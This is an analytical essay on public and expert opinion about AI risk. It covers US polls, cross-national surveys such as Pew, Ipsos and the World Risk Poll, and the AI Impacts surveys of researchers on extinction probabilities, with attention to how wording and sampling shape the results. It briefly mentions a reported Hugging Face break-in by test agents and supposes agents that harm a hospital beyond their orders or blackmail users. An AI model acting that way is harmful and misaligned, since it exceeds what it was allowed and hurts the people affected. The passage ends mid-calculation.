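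Roser's title says that more Americans are negative "no matter how you ask", but not every published poll agrees. In a July HarrisX survey of 2,011 registered voters, 56 per cent had a favourable view of AI and 36 per cent an unfavourable one (Barrab 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). A 2026 NBC poll of voters found 26 per cent favourable and 46 per cent negative. Undecided voters cannot explain the difference, because among those who took a side, 61 per cent were favourable in the HarrisX poll and 36 per cent in NBC's. How the pollsters chose their samples, or what they asked first, may have mattered. Still, one favourable poll is weak evidence against five random samples that agree.

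### Rating benefits and harms separately

Separate questions let people expect both. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, the share who expected both was at least

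69.5 + 51.7 − 100 = 21.2 per cent,

and it could have been as high as 51.7 per cent. A pollster who asked only which outcomes would be greater could not have found this group.

In the same survey, more people agreed that AI would make life better for the average person (45.4 per cent) than that it would make life worse (34.9 per cent). The mention of science probably made the answers more favourable. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes a Gallup survey in which six in ten people thought AI would improve American scientific research, but only 43 per cent thought it would help the economy and 37 per cent national security. People asked about AI in general may think of chatbots, job cuts or data centres before scientific research.

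The balance also depends on whose life the question is about. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026), 63 per cent of voters thought AI mostly hurt privacy and 13 per cent thought it mostly helped. For job creation the split was 56 to 21, but for voters' own lives it was only 30 to 26. The Pew figures in the table show the same pattern, with a 24-point negative lead for society and an 8-point lead for oneself. People might be too optimistic about themselves, or too pessimistic about a society they know largely from the news. Both answers could also be right, because AI might help most people with their own work while damaging elections that affect everyone.

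Partisan differences can also depend on whether a pollster asks about risk alone. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in late September. That 24-point gap is much larger than the 7-point gap on Pew's balance question, where 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The word "very" probably accounts for some of the difference, since Republicans may see the same risks as serious but not very serious.

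### People using AI, or AI acting alone

Quinnipiac also asked in September whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about humans and 33 per cent about agents. Another 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 per cent gave no opinion.

A computer scientist at the university concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about human misuse. The poll doesn't show this, because it counted how many people were more worried about misuse and did not measure how much more. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 rate their worry about misuse at 8 out of 10 and their worry about agents at 7, while the other 40 rate misuse at 3 and agents at 10. Misuse wins the forced choice by 60 to 40, but the average ratings are

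misuse: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0, and

agents: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2.

The same poll contains evidence that many people fear both. Since 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 52 per cent chose human misuse as the greater worry, at least 25 per cent must have done both. Some of them may have imagined people using those systems as weapons. But it would be wrong to read the 52 per cent as people who don't worry about AI systems themselves.

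CBS News and YouGov asked separately about human misuse of AI and AI acting on its own in a poll that same month, and found majorities worried about each. Misuse worried more people, as in Quinnipiac's poll. But a politician would probably conclude from Quinnipiac's figures that only a minority worry about autonomous AI, and from the CBS results that a majority do.

The order may also depend on whether the pollster names the dangers. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and asked those who saw high risks to explain why in their own words. According to New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025), 17 per cent mentioned losing control of AI, 11 per cent malicious use and 9 per cent jobs, which puts loss of control ahead of misuse. The two results can both be right, because people who mention losing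 control may mean weak regulation or over-reliance on AI rather than rogue agents. Answers to an open question also reflect what comes to mind first, which may not be what people fear most once they hear the alternatives.

Some dangers fit neither of Quinnipiac's answers. A thief might order an AI agent to steal from a bank, and the agent might disable a hospital's computers along the way, which the thief never wanted. The thief started the crime, but the agent chose the method that caused the worst harm. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff gave the agents a task without intending an attack on anyone. One respondent could reasonably blame the people who ran the test and another could blame the agents, even if both feared the same thing happening again.

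Other pollsters combine human misuse and machines acting alone in a single question. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), Demand Progress asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three per cent said yes and 17 per cent no. The wording suggests that someone is using AI to do harm, but a system that blackmails its user sounds more like one acting alone. The result doesn't show which example people had in mind. Demand Progress is also an advocacy group that had an interest in a high figure.

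Pollsters also use terms that many respondents may not know. Eileen Yam, who directs science research at Pew, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that 95 per cent of American adults had heard at least a little about AI. But she said it was not at the front of most people's minds, so pollsters had to design questions about it very carefully. Someone who has heard of AI may still have no clear idea what an "autonomous AI agent" is. Pollsters could avoid both the jargon and the forced choice by describing a few short cases, including one in which an agent exceeds a criminal's orders, and asking people to rate each.

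People also seem to dislike AI acting alone even when nobody expects a catastrophe. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision about someone applying for a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or waiting for medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent thought nobody should use AI for it at all. Because a company or court would choose to give AI these decisions, this fear concerns both the people who delegate and the machine that decides.

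### Stop, slow down or carry on

Among people who see both promise and danger in AI, the share who want to stop development depends heavily on what other options a poll offers.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Many people must have supported both, although companies cannot pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but this overlap would make the results hard to interpret whoever ran the survey.

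According to The Blaze, 48 per cent of respondents to Politico's September 2026 poll wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 per cent wanted it to continue, and 22 per cent didn't know. Among people who had voted for Trump, 44 per cent wanted a pause and 40 per cent wanted development to continue. Among Harris voters, 58 per cent wanted a pause and 28 per cent wanted it to continue.

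Quinnipiac offered four answers that month, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Another 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Support for stopping seems to shrink when the alternatives are more attractive and the stop is more permanent. The polls also differed in their samples and conditions, so the exact drop from two-thirds to 48 and then to 30 per cent means little. But a campaigner who quotes two-thirds and an AI company that quotes 30 per cent may be describing much the same public opinion.

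Support for slower development is more consistent. In 2023 Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported an AIPI poll in which 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 55 per cent said slowing down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right speed and 8 per cent too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

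These results don't show that support for a slowdown has fallen since 2023, because the three questions differ. The questions also leave out the downsides of a slowdown. Quinnipiac came closer to including one when it asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Eighty-six per cent were in favour and 9 per cent against. But slower development is hardly a downside to people who already think AI is moving too fast. Telling them that a slowdown might delay a cancer treatment by five years would be a better test.

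### The competition with China

The main argument against slowing down, and the one Trump has used, is that China would gain an advantage. The CBS poll suggests that many Americans find this persuasive. Most thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China. Most also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. These beliefs seem to be why so few wanted to stop AI completely.

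When pollsters ask people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, however, a large majority chooses safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to manage the risks, while two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

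The wording of both questions favours caution somewhat, because few people want to reject "safely and responsibly". A 2024 AIPI question favoured it more, because it described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred this "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Given that description, even a voter who worried mainly about China could have chosen the careful approach.

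AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately rather than choose between them. About 80 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

In the CBS poll, people wanted both to slow down AI development and to develop AI faster than China. They could have both if China also slowed down or if American companies had a large enough lead, but many respondents may not have thought about how to reconcile the two. A pollster could find out by asking whether they would still support a slowdown if China refused to join it, and then if China was likely to overtake the United States.

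Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Although industry came first, 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some CBS respondents said companies and the government should share the responsibility, an answer the Fox poll did not offer.

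## Public opinion outside the United States

In 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34 per cent across 25 countries, according to the Pew Research Center study *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Only Italians were as worried. Other international surveys also show large differences between countries, but their results conflict for some regions, and their questions are about AI in general rather than about human extinction.

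### One question in 25 countries

Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. It interviewed people by phone in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries, and face to face in ten other countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria. In Australia, it used a randomly recruited panel. The study therefore reached many people who are not online, but it did not cover China. The table shows 13 of the 25 countries. Its last column gives the share who trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

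| Country | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) | No answer (%) | Heard a lot about AI (%) | Trust own country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 47 | 44 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 2 | 45 | 37 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 0 | 44 | 65 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 22 | 36 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 1 | 41 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 | 41 | 57 |
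| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 | 18 | 74 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 51 | 70 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 53 | 41 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 46 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 | 36 | 72 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 14 | 89 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 21 | 55 |

On average, 46 per cent of people in the four wealthy English-speaking countries were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 24 per cent in Indonesia, Japan, India and South Korea. The share who were mainly excited was only about 6 points higher in the Asian countries. The rest of the 22-point gap comes from people who were equally concerned and excited (9 points) or gave no answer (7 points). People in Italy, Brazil and Greece were about as likely to be mainly concerned as people in the United States and Australia.

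India's low figure owes a good deal to the 26 per cent who gave no answer. Among Indians who did answer, 19 / 74, or about 26 per cent, were mainly concerned, close to the figure for Japan. Many of them also knew very little about the subject. When Pew asked Indians how much they had heard about AI, 54 per cent said nothing at all or gave no answer. Since 74 per cent gave an opinion on AI in daily life, at least

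74 + 54 − 100 = 28 per cent

had an opinion without having said that they had heard of AI. They may have relied on Pew's description of it as designed to learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, which sounds harmless enough.

In most of the 25 countries, people aged 50 and over were more likely than people under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. In Greece the shares were 59 and 18 per cent, but in the United States the gap was small. In most American polls on extinction, however, young people are more worried than older people.

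### Excitement and nervousness

The Ipsos AI Monitor, a mostly online survey, asks in separate questions whether products and services using AI make people excited or nervous. The table gives the regional averages from the latest edition, which covers 32 countries (Ipsos, 2026).

| Region | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64 | 52 |
| Latin America | 56 | 47 |
| Europe | 39 | 50 |
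| North America | 29 | 65 |

People in the Asia-Pacific region were far more excited about AI than Europeans, but about equally nervous. At least 16 per cent of people in the Asia-Pacific region must have been both. North Americans stood out on both measures, and the British resembled them, with 62 per cent nervous and 29 per cent excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

Optimism about AI may have peaked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the share of people who thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose in many countries between 2022 and 2025. Ipsos's 2026 survey found that this share had fallen in 17 of the 28 countries it had also surveyed the year before.

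*Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* reports a 2024 poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that offered no middle answer. Fifty-two per cent of Australians thought AI's potential risks to society outweighed its potential benefits, and 45 per cent thought the reverse. The share who saw more risk was close to the 49 per cent whom Pew found mainly concerned a year later, but the share who saw more benefit was more than three times the share Pew found mainly excited. As in the American polls, people who would choose a middle answer may lean towards AI's benefits if none is offered.

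### The World Risk Poll

The World Risk Poll covers many more countries, but its published results on AI date from before ChatGPT. In 2021 Gallup asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country in the next 20 years". It ran the poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39 per cent of people worldwide said AI would mostly help and 28 per cent said it would mostly harm.

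Views differed widely by region. In Eastern Asia, 57 per cent expected AI to mostly help and 13 per cent expected it to mostly harm, while in Eastern Africa 51 per cent expected it to mostly harm, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. The 2019 poll included a similar question about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions". The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* gives the shares expecting mostly harm as 49 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, 47 in North America, 43 in Europe, 25 in Southeast Asia and 9 in China.

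The surveys conflict most on Southeast Asia. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which uses Ipsos data, places the region's countries among the most optimistic in the world. But Roupakia's *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia*, which uses the World Risk Poll, finds the region less hopeful than average. Only 36 per cent of its men and 30 per cent of its women thought AI would mostly help, compared with 42 and 35 per cent worldwide. Few people there expected harm either, so many must have given some other answer, which may partly explain the conflict. The arrival of chatbots may also have changed opinions, or the people Ipsos reaches online may like technology more than others in the region do.

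### Few questions about extinction

None of the questions above mentions human extinction. Pew asks about daily life, Ipsos about products and services, and the World Risk Poll about help and harm within one country. Artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental tasks, was also "almost absent" from the 251 studies of public attitudes that Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. About 28 per cent of those studies covered the United States, 9 per cent the United Kingdom, 8 per cent China and 6 per cent India. The reviewers used English search terms, so they may have missed polls published in other languages.

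British surveys address the subject somewhat more directly. In the 2019 survey of hopes and fears, 30 per cent of people who had heard of AI thought computers were likely to become more powerful than people. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a poll in which one in five people thought AI would lead to civil unrest. Neither result measures how many Britons expect extinction.

These surveys have no figures for the United Kingdom, the European Union, China or India comparable to those from American polls on extinction. Claims that Asians fear extinction less than Americans do are therefore based on answers to other questions.

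### Opportunity, risk and regulation in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey asked directly about "human society", and respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". In most countries the answers leaned towards opportunity, most strongly in China.

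The scale measures fear of catastrophe poorly because its labels describe how often AI is a risk rather than how bad the risk is. Someone who thinks AI will usually help people, but that there is a 10 per cent chance it will wipe them out, could reasonably answer "usually an opportunity".

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed each person nine pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which one in each pair they preferred. The regulations differed in whether they aimed at people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed people's choices.

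Overall, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. The effect was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil. It was only 3 points in India and 1 in China, and neither was statistically significant. Yet Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7, while Indian respondents agreed least, averaging 4.8. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for rules written by governments.

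People in five of the seven countries favoured international rules on AI over national ones. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference.

### Online samples and translated scales

Lundgren and Tallberg recruited respondents from online panels, which are least representative where many people are offline or have little education. Only 5 per cent of their Indian sample had a low level of education, while 58 per cent had a high level. To correct for this, the company that ran the survey counted some Indians about 17 times as much as an average respondent. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.39, so the design effect was roughly

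1 + 2.39² ≈ 6.7.

The 2,060 Indian interviews were therefore about as precise as 307 from a simple random sample. The same calculation gives about 306 for South Africa and 444 for the United Kingdom, but more than 1,900 for China. Weighting also can't show what offline people think. It assumes that the few less-educated people on the panel resemble the many who aren't on it.

Some respondents did not read the questions carefully. To test attention, the researchers included a question with instructions to disregard its apparent topic and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". In India 53 per cent failed this test, compared with 29 per cent in South Africa. The main results hardly changed when the researchers excluded everyone who had failed.

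Translation creates a different problem. "Nervous" can suggest mild unease in one language and real fear in another, and people in different countries may use the same scale differently. Chinese respondents rated *every* proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a habit of answering rather than to greater enthusiasm. Suppose that a person's rating is *opinion* + *habit*. The habit distorts a comparison of Chinese and German averages, but it disappears when the same person compares two proposals:

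(*opinion A* + *habit*) − (*opinion B* + *habit*) = *opinion A* − *opinion B*.

The choices between proposals are therefore safer to compare across countries than average ratings. China ranks first in support for regulation by average rating, so its position may partly reflect this habit. In South Korea, 61 per cent chose Pew's middle answer, which could likewise reflect a preference for moderate answers as well as mixed feelings.

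### Why do countries differ?

Familiarity with AI is one possible explanation. In many places, people who have heard more about AI are more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39 per cent of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). If familiarity also explained the differences between countries, concern should be lower in countries where more people have heard a lot about AI.

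Pew's figures for the 25 countries show no such pattern. Concern was, if anything, higher in countries where more people had heard a lot about AI. The correlation between hearing a lot and being mainly concerned is about 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It falls to about 0.23 after excluding people who gave no answer about concern, and with so few countries, either figure could be due to chance. Within a country, people who already like AI may read more about it.

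In 20 of the 21 countries that Ipsos (2026) covered in a survey paid for by Google, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year. Whether people have used AI therefore no longer distinguishes worried countries from enthusiastic ones very well, though how they use it still might.

Economic hopes fit the data better. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, also tend to be the ones that most expect it to help their economies. But the same people gave both answers, and a generally positive view of AI could produce both. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care less about safety because they hope technology will bring growth. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

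A related explanation from Lloyd's Register Foundation is that Eastern Asia is optimistic because China, Japan and South Korea are leaders in developing AI. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States is also a leader and its people are among the most worried.

Trust in government is a better-supported explanation for differences in concern. Across Pew's 25 countries, the share of people who trust their own country to regulate AI has a correlation of about −0.5 with the share who are mainly concerned, and leaving out people who gave no answer about concern hardly changes it. On average, concern is about a third of a percentage point lower for each additional point of trust. Comparing the American parties provides a rough check. In 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. At the same rate, that 18-point difference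 in trust would correspond to a 6-point difference in concern. Pew found a 7-point difference in 2026, though the close match may be luck.

Trust still does not explain most of the variation. Australians and Canadians were worried even though they trusted their countries, while the Japanese had little trust but were not very worried. Enthusiasm for AI may also lead people to trust its regulators, rather than trust making them enthusiastic. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who trusted their government were somewhat less likely to see AI as a risk (a correlation of −0.26), and the link was stronger for trust in technology companies (−0.37). Trust in these companies may therefore matter more than trust in government.

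News coverage is the least tested explanation. North American newspapers are more negative about AI than English-language papers in China and India, which matches the difference in opinion. But researchers have not shown that coverage causes that difference, and most Chinese and Indians don't read their news in English. The difference is also older than the recent wave of alarming stories. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Europeans and North Americans were already several times as likely as the Chinese to expect harm from AI.

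## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its surveys are the main source of the claim that experts see a 5 or 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI, although the researchers answered a broader question.

### How the surveys work

Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team lists the researchers who published at certain leading venues, finds as many of their email addresses as it can, and writes to each person individually. The first two surveys covered NeurIPS and ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and invited about 20,000 people.

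The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. It had also tested the questions by having people think aloud while they answered.

AI Impacts puts most questions to a random 5 to 50 per cent of respondents, which lets it ask more questions in total. For example, only a quarter of respondents answered one question about extinction because the others received a different version of it. This has caused some confusion, since critics may assume that the others refused to answer. In 2023 at least 95 per cent of respondents answered some version of each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction.

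The numbers of respondents in the table come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates and the latest median come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, and the other medians come from the FAQ. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Venues | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Median answers to the extinction questions |
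|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | About 2060 | 5%, 5% and 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 5%, 5%, 5% and 10% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 10% on the general wording |

The expected date changed most between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers' estimates of extinction risk hardly changed in those months, so they apparently did not think that earlier arrival made AI much more dangerous.

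### The wording of the extinction questions

AI Impacts has used three versions of its main question. All of them begin "What probability do you put on" and ask about something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit.

| Version | Cause | Time limit | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
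| General | "future AI advances" | None | 5% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 5% |

In 2023, AI Impacts gave the general version to about half of respondents, picked at random, and each of the other versions to about a quarter.

The loss-of-control version covers fewer possibilities than the general one, which also includes terrorists or governments using AI to destroy humanity. Its probability therefore cannot be higher, yet the researchers' median estimate for it was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. The public made a similar mistake when more people worried that nuclear weapons would end humanity than that humanity would end at all. Perhaps researchers, too, find a disaster more believable when the question describes how it would happen.

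Every respondent also received a question about the long-run result of HLMI, assuming it is built. Respondents were to give a probability for each of five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever be built could give the last outcome a high probability here but a low one in the general question.

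Grace included the word "disempowerment" because she was interested in any outcome that would effectively end human history, even if some people survived. She concedes that this wording makes it unclear how much of each answer refers to literal extinction. A respondent who answers 10 per cent might mean 9 per cent for permanent rule by machines and 1 per cent for everyone dying. Grace thinks the share for extinction may be low, partly because some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments.

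### Hope and fear in the first three surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey's median probabilities for the five long-run outcomes: 20 per cent for extremely good, 25 for good, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad and 5 for extremely bad. They add up to only 80 per cent because each is the middle answer for one outcome, and the five can come from different people, so together they do not represent a typical researcher's forecast.

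Half of the same researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, the best-known route to catastrophe, was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, while 29 per cent thought it likely or quite likely. The median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome therefore did not depend on most researchers accepting that argument.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the much larger survey of October 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 1,321 people asked the general question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Kestin and Soares compared these figures with the far higher estimates of their Harvard audience. People also quote a mean of 14.4 per cent from this survey, which comes from the hundred-year version of the question. Depending on the question, between a third and a half of respondents gave at least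 10 per cent.

In AI Impacts' summary, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, when the extinction warnings were already in the news. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (about 10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Its 2023 survey had about 1,200 more respondents, although AI Impacts calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers conducted at the time.

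The median answer to the general question was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to all three versions, the mean was 18.2 per cent. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

The median on the general question doubled in 14 months, but this exaggerates the change in opinion. The mean rose by only about 2 points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few of them change their minds. In the pooled answers,

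0.51 × 1,489 ≈ 759 people

gave at least 10 per cent, and 745 were enough for a majority. If only about 15 of them had answered 5 per cent instead, the pooled median would have fallen below 10. The two surveys are consistent with a modest increase in concern among researchers, and provide little evidence that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

Respondents also rated how much concern various dangers deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 83 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion followed at 77 per cent. Around 70 per cent were as concerned about each of three other dangers: dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and growing inequality. Powerful AI with badly chosen goals worried 46 per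 cent. The order is similar in American polls, where people also worry more about fake videos than about extinction.

The researchers were evenly divided over how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked which worldwide pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Support for a *much* slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. The researchers agreed far more about research on AI safety, with 72 per cent wanting more or much more of it. A researcher can thus give catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and still want AI to advance faster, perhaps because of its benefits or because a delay might not make it safer.

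All these answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Researchers gave them before the release of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from inside the companies, so the 10 per cent figure does not measure their reaction to the events of 2026. The respondents may have become more worried since, or less worried if they think developers have handled newer systems well.

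### A difference of 56 years

The dates that researchers predict for advanced AI depend heavily on how AI Impacts words the question. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same chance that machines could automate every occupation by 2098.

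An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, yet the researchers put it 56 years later. The gap was already wide in 2016, when the 50 per cent date for HLMI was 45 years away and the median respondent gave full automation of labour an even chance within 100 years. According to Portfolio, Grace and her co-authors do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and wording may contribute.

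"Every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" may make respondents think of nurses, judges and football coaches, whom people might not want to replace even if they could. The question is about what machines could do, but respondents could easily misread it and let that reluctance affect their answers.

AI Impacts also varies how it asks for a date. Some respondents see a list of years and give a probability for each, while others see a list of probabilities and give a year for each. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace and her colleagues have kept all the versions because their early surveys showed that the choice of version affected the answers. The same survey can yield both 2042 and 2098, so a company can quote the earlier date to sound ambitious and a politician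 can quote the later one to postpone a decision.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found other contradictions in the 2023 answers. Respondents gave only about a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. He thinks this is absurd, because if a machine with a completely different kind of mind beat people at everything, it would not do so by only a little. He also argues that the probabilities for what AI would be able to do by 2043 are inconsistent with each other. Some of these conflicts may come from combining the answers of people who were each consistent. But the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations is so wide, and has lasted through so many surveys, that many researchers have probably not thought the matter through.

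The extinction answers look steadier, with medians between 5 and 10 per cent across different versions and years. This may be partly because all versions of the main question describe the outcome in nearly the same words, while AI Impacts has varied its questions about dates more.

### The nine in ten who did not answer

A common criticism of the surveys is that most of the people invited did not take part. The response rate was 15 per cent in 2023 and about 10 per cent in 2024. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly objected that researchers who are not worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

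AI Impacts considers these response rates normal. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton, in which the median rate was 26 per cent but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10 per cent. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4 per cent. These comparisons show that AI Impacts' rates were not unusually low, but they don't rule out bias in its sample, because all of these surveys could be biased.

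Grace's evidence on who answered is more useful. The invitation did not mention risk, so people who found extinction implausible had no obvious reason to delete it. Respondents could leave when they reached the questions on risk, but about 95 per cent of those who answered anything in 2023 finished the survey. About 15 per cent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

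People who work on AI safety were probably more likely to reply, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3 per cent of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Even if all of them gave answers above the median, removing them would move the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, where Grace reports that the figure was still 5 per cent. She also found a median of 5 per cent among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. This is strong evidence that a committed minority did not produce the 2023 result.

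The 10 per cent median of 2024 is less secure. Of the 1,580 people in the analysis, 91 are missing from the pooled answers about extinction. If all of them would have given less than 10 per cent, the share giving at least 10 falls to

759 / 1,580 ≈ 48 per cent,

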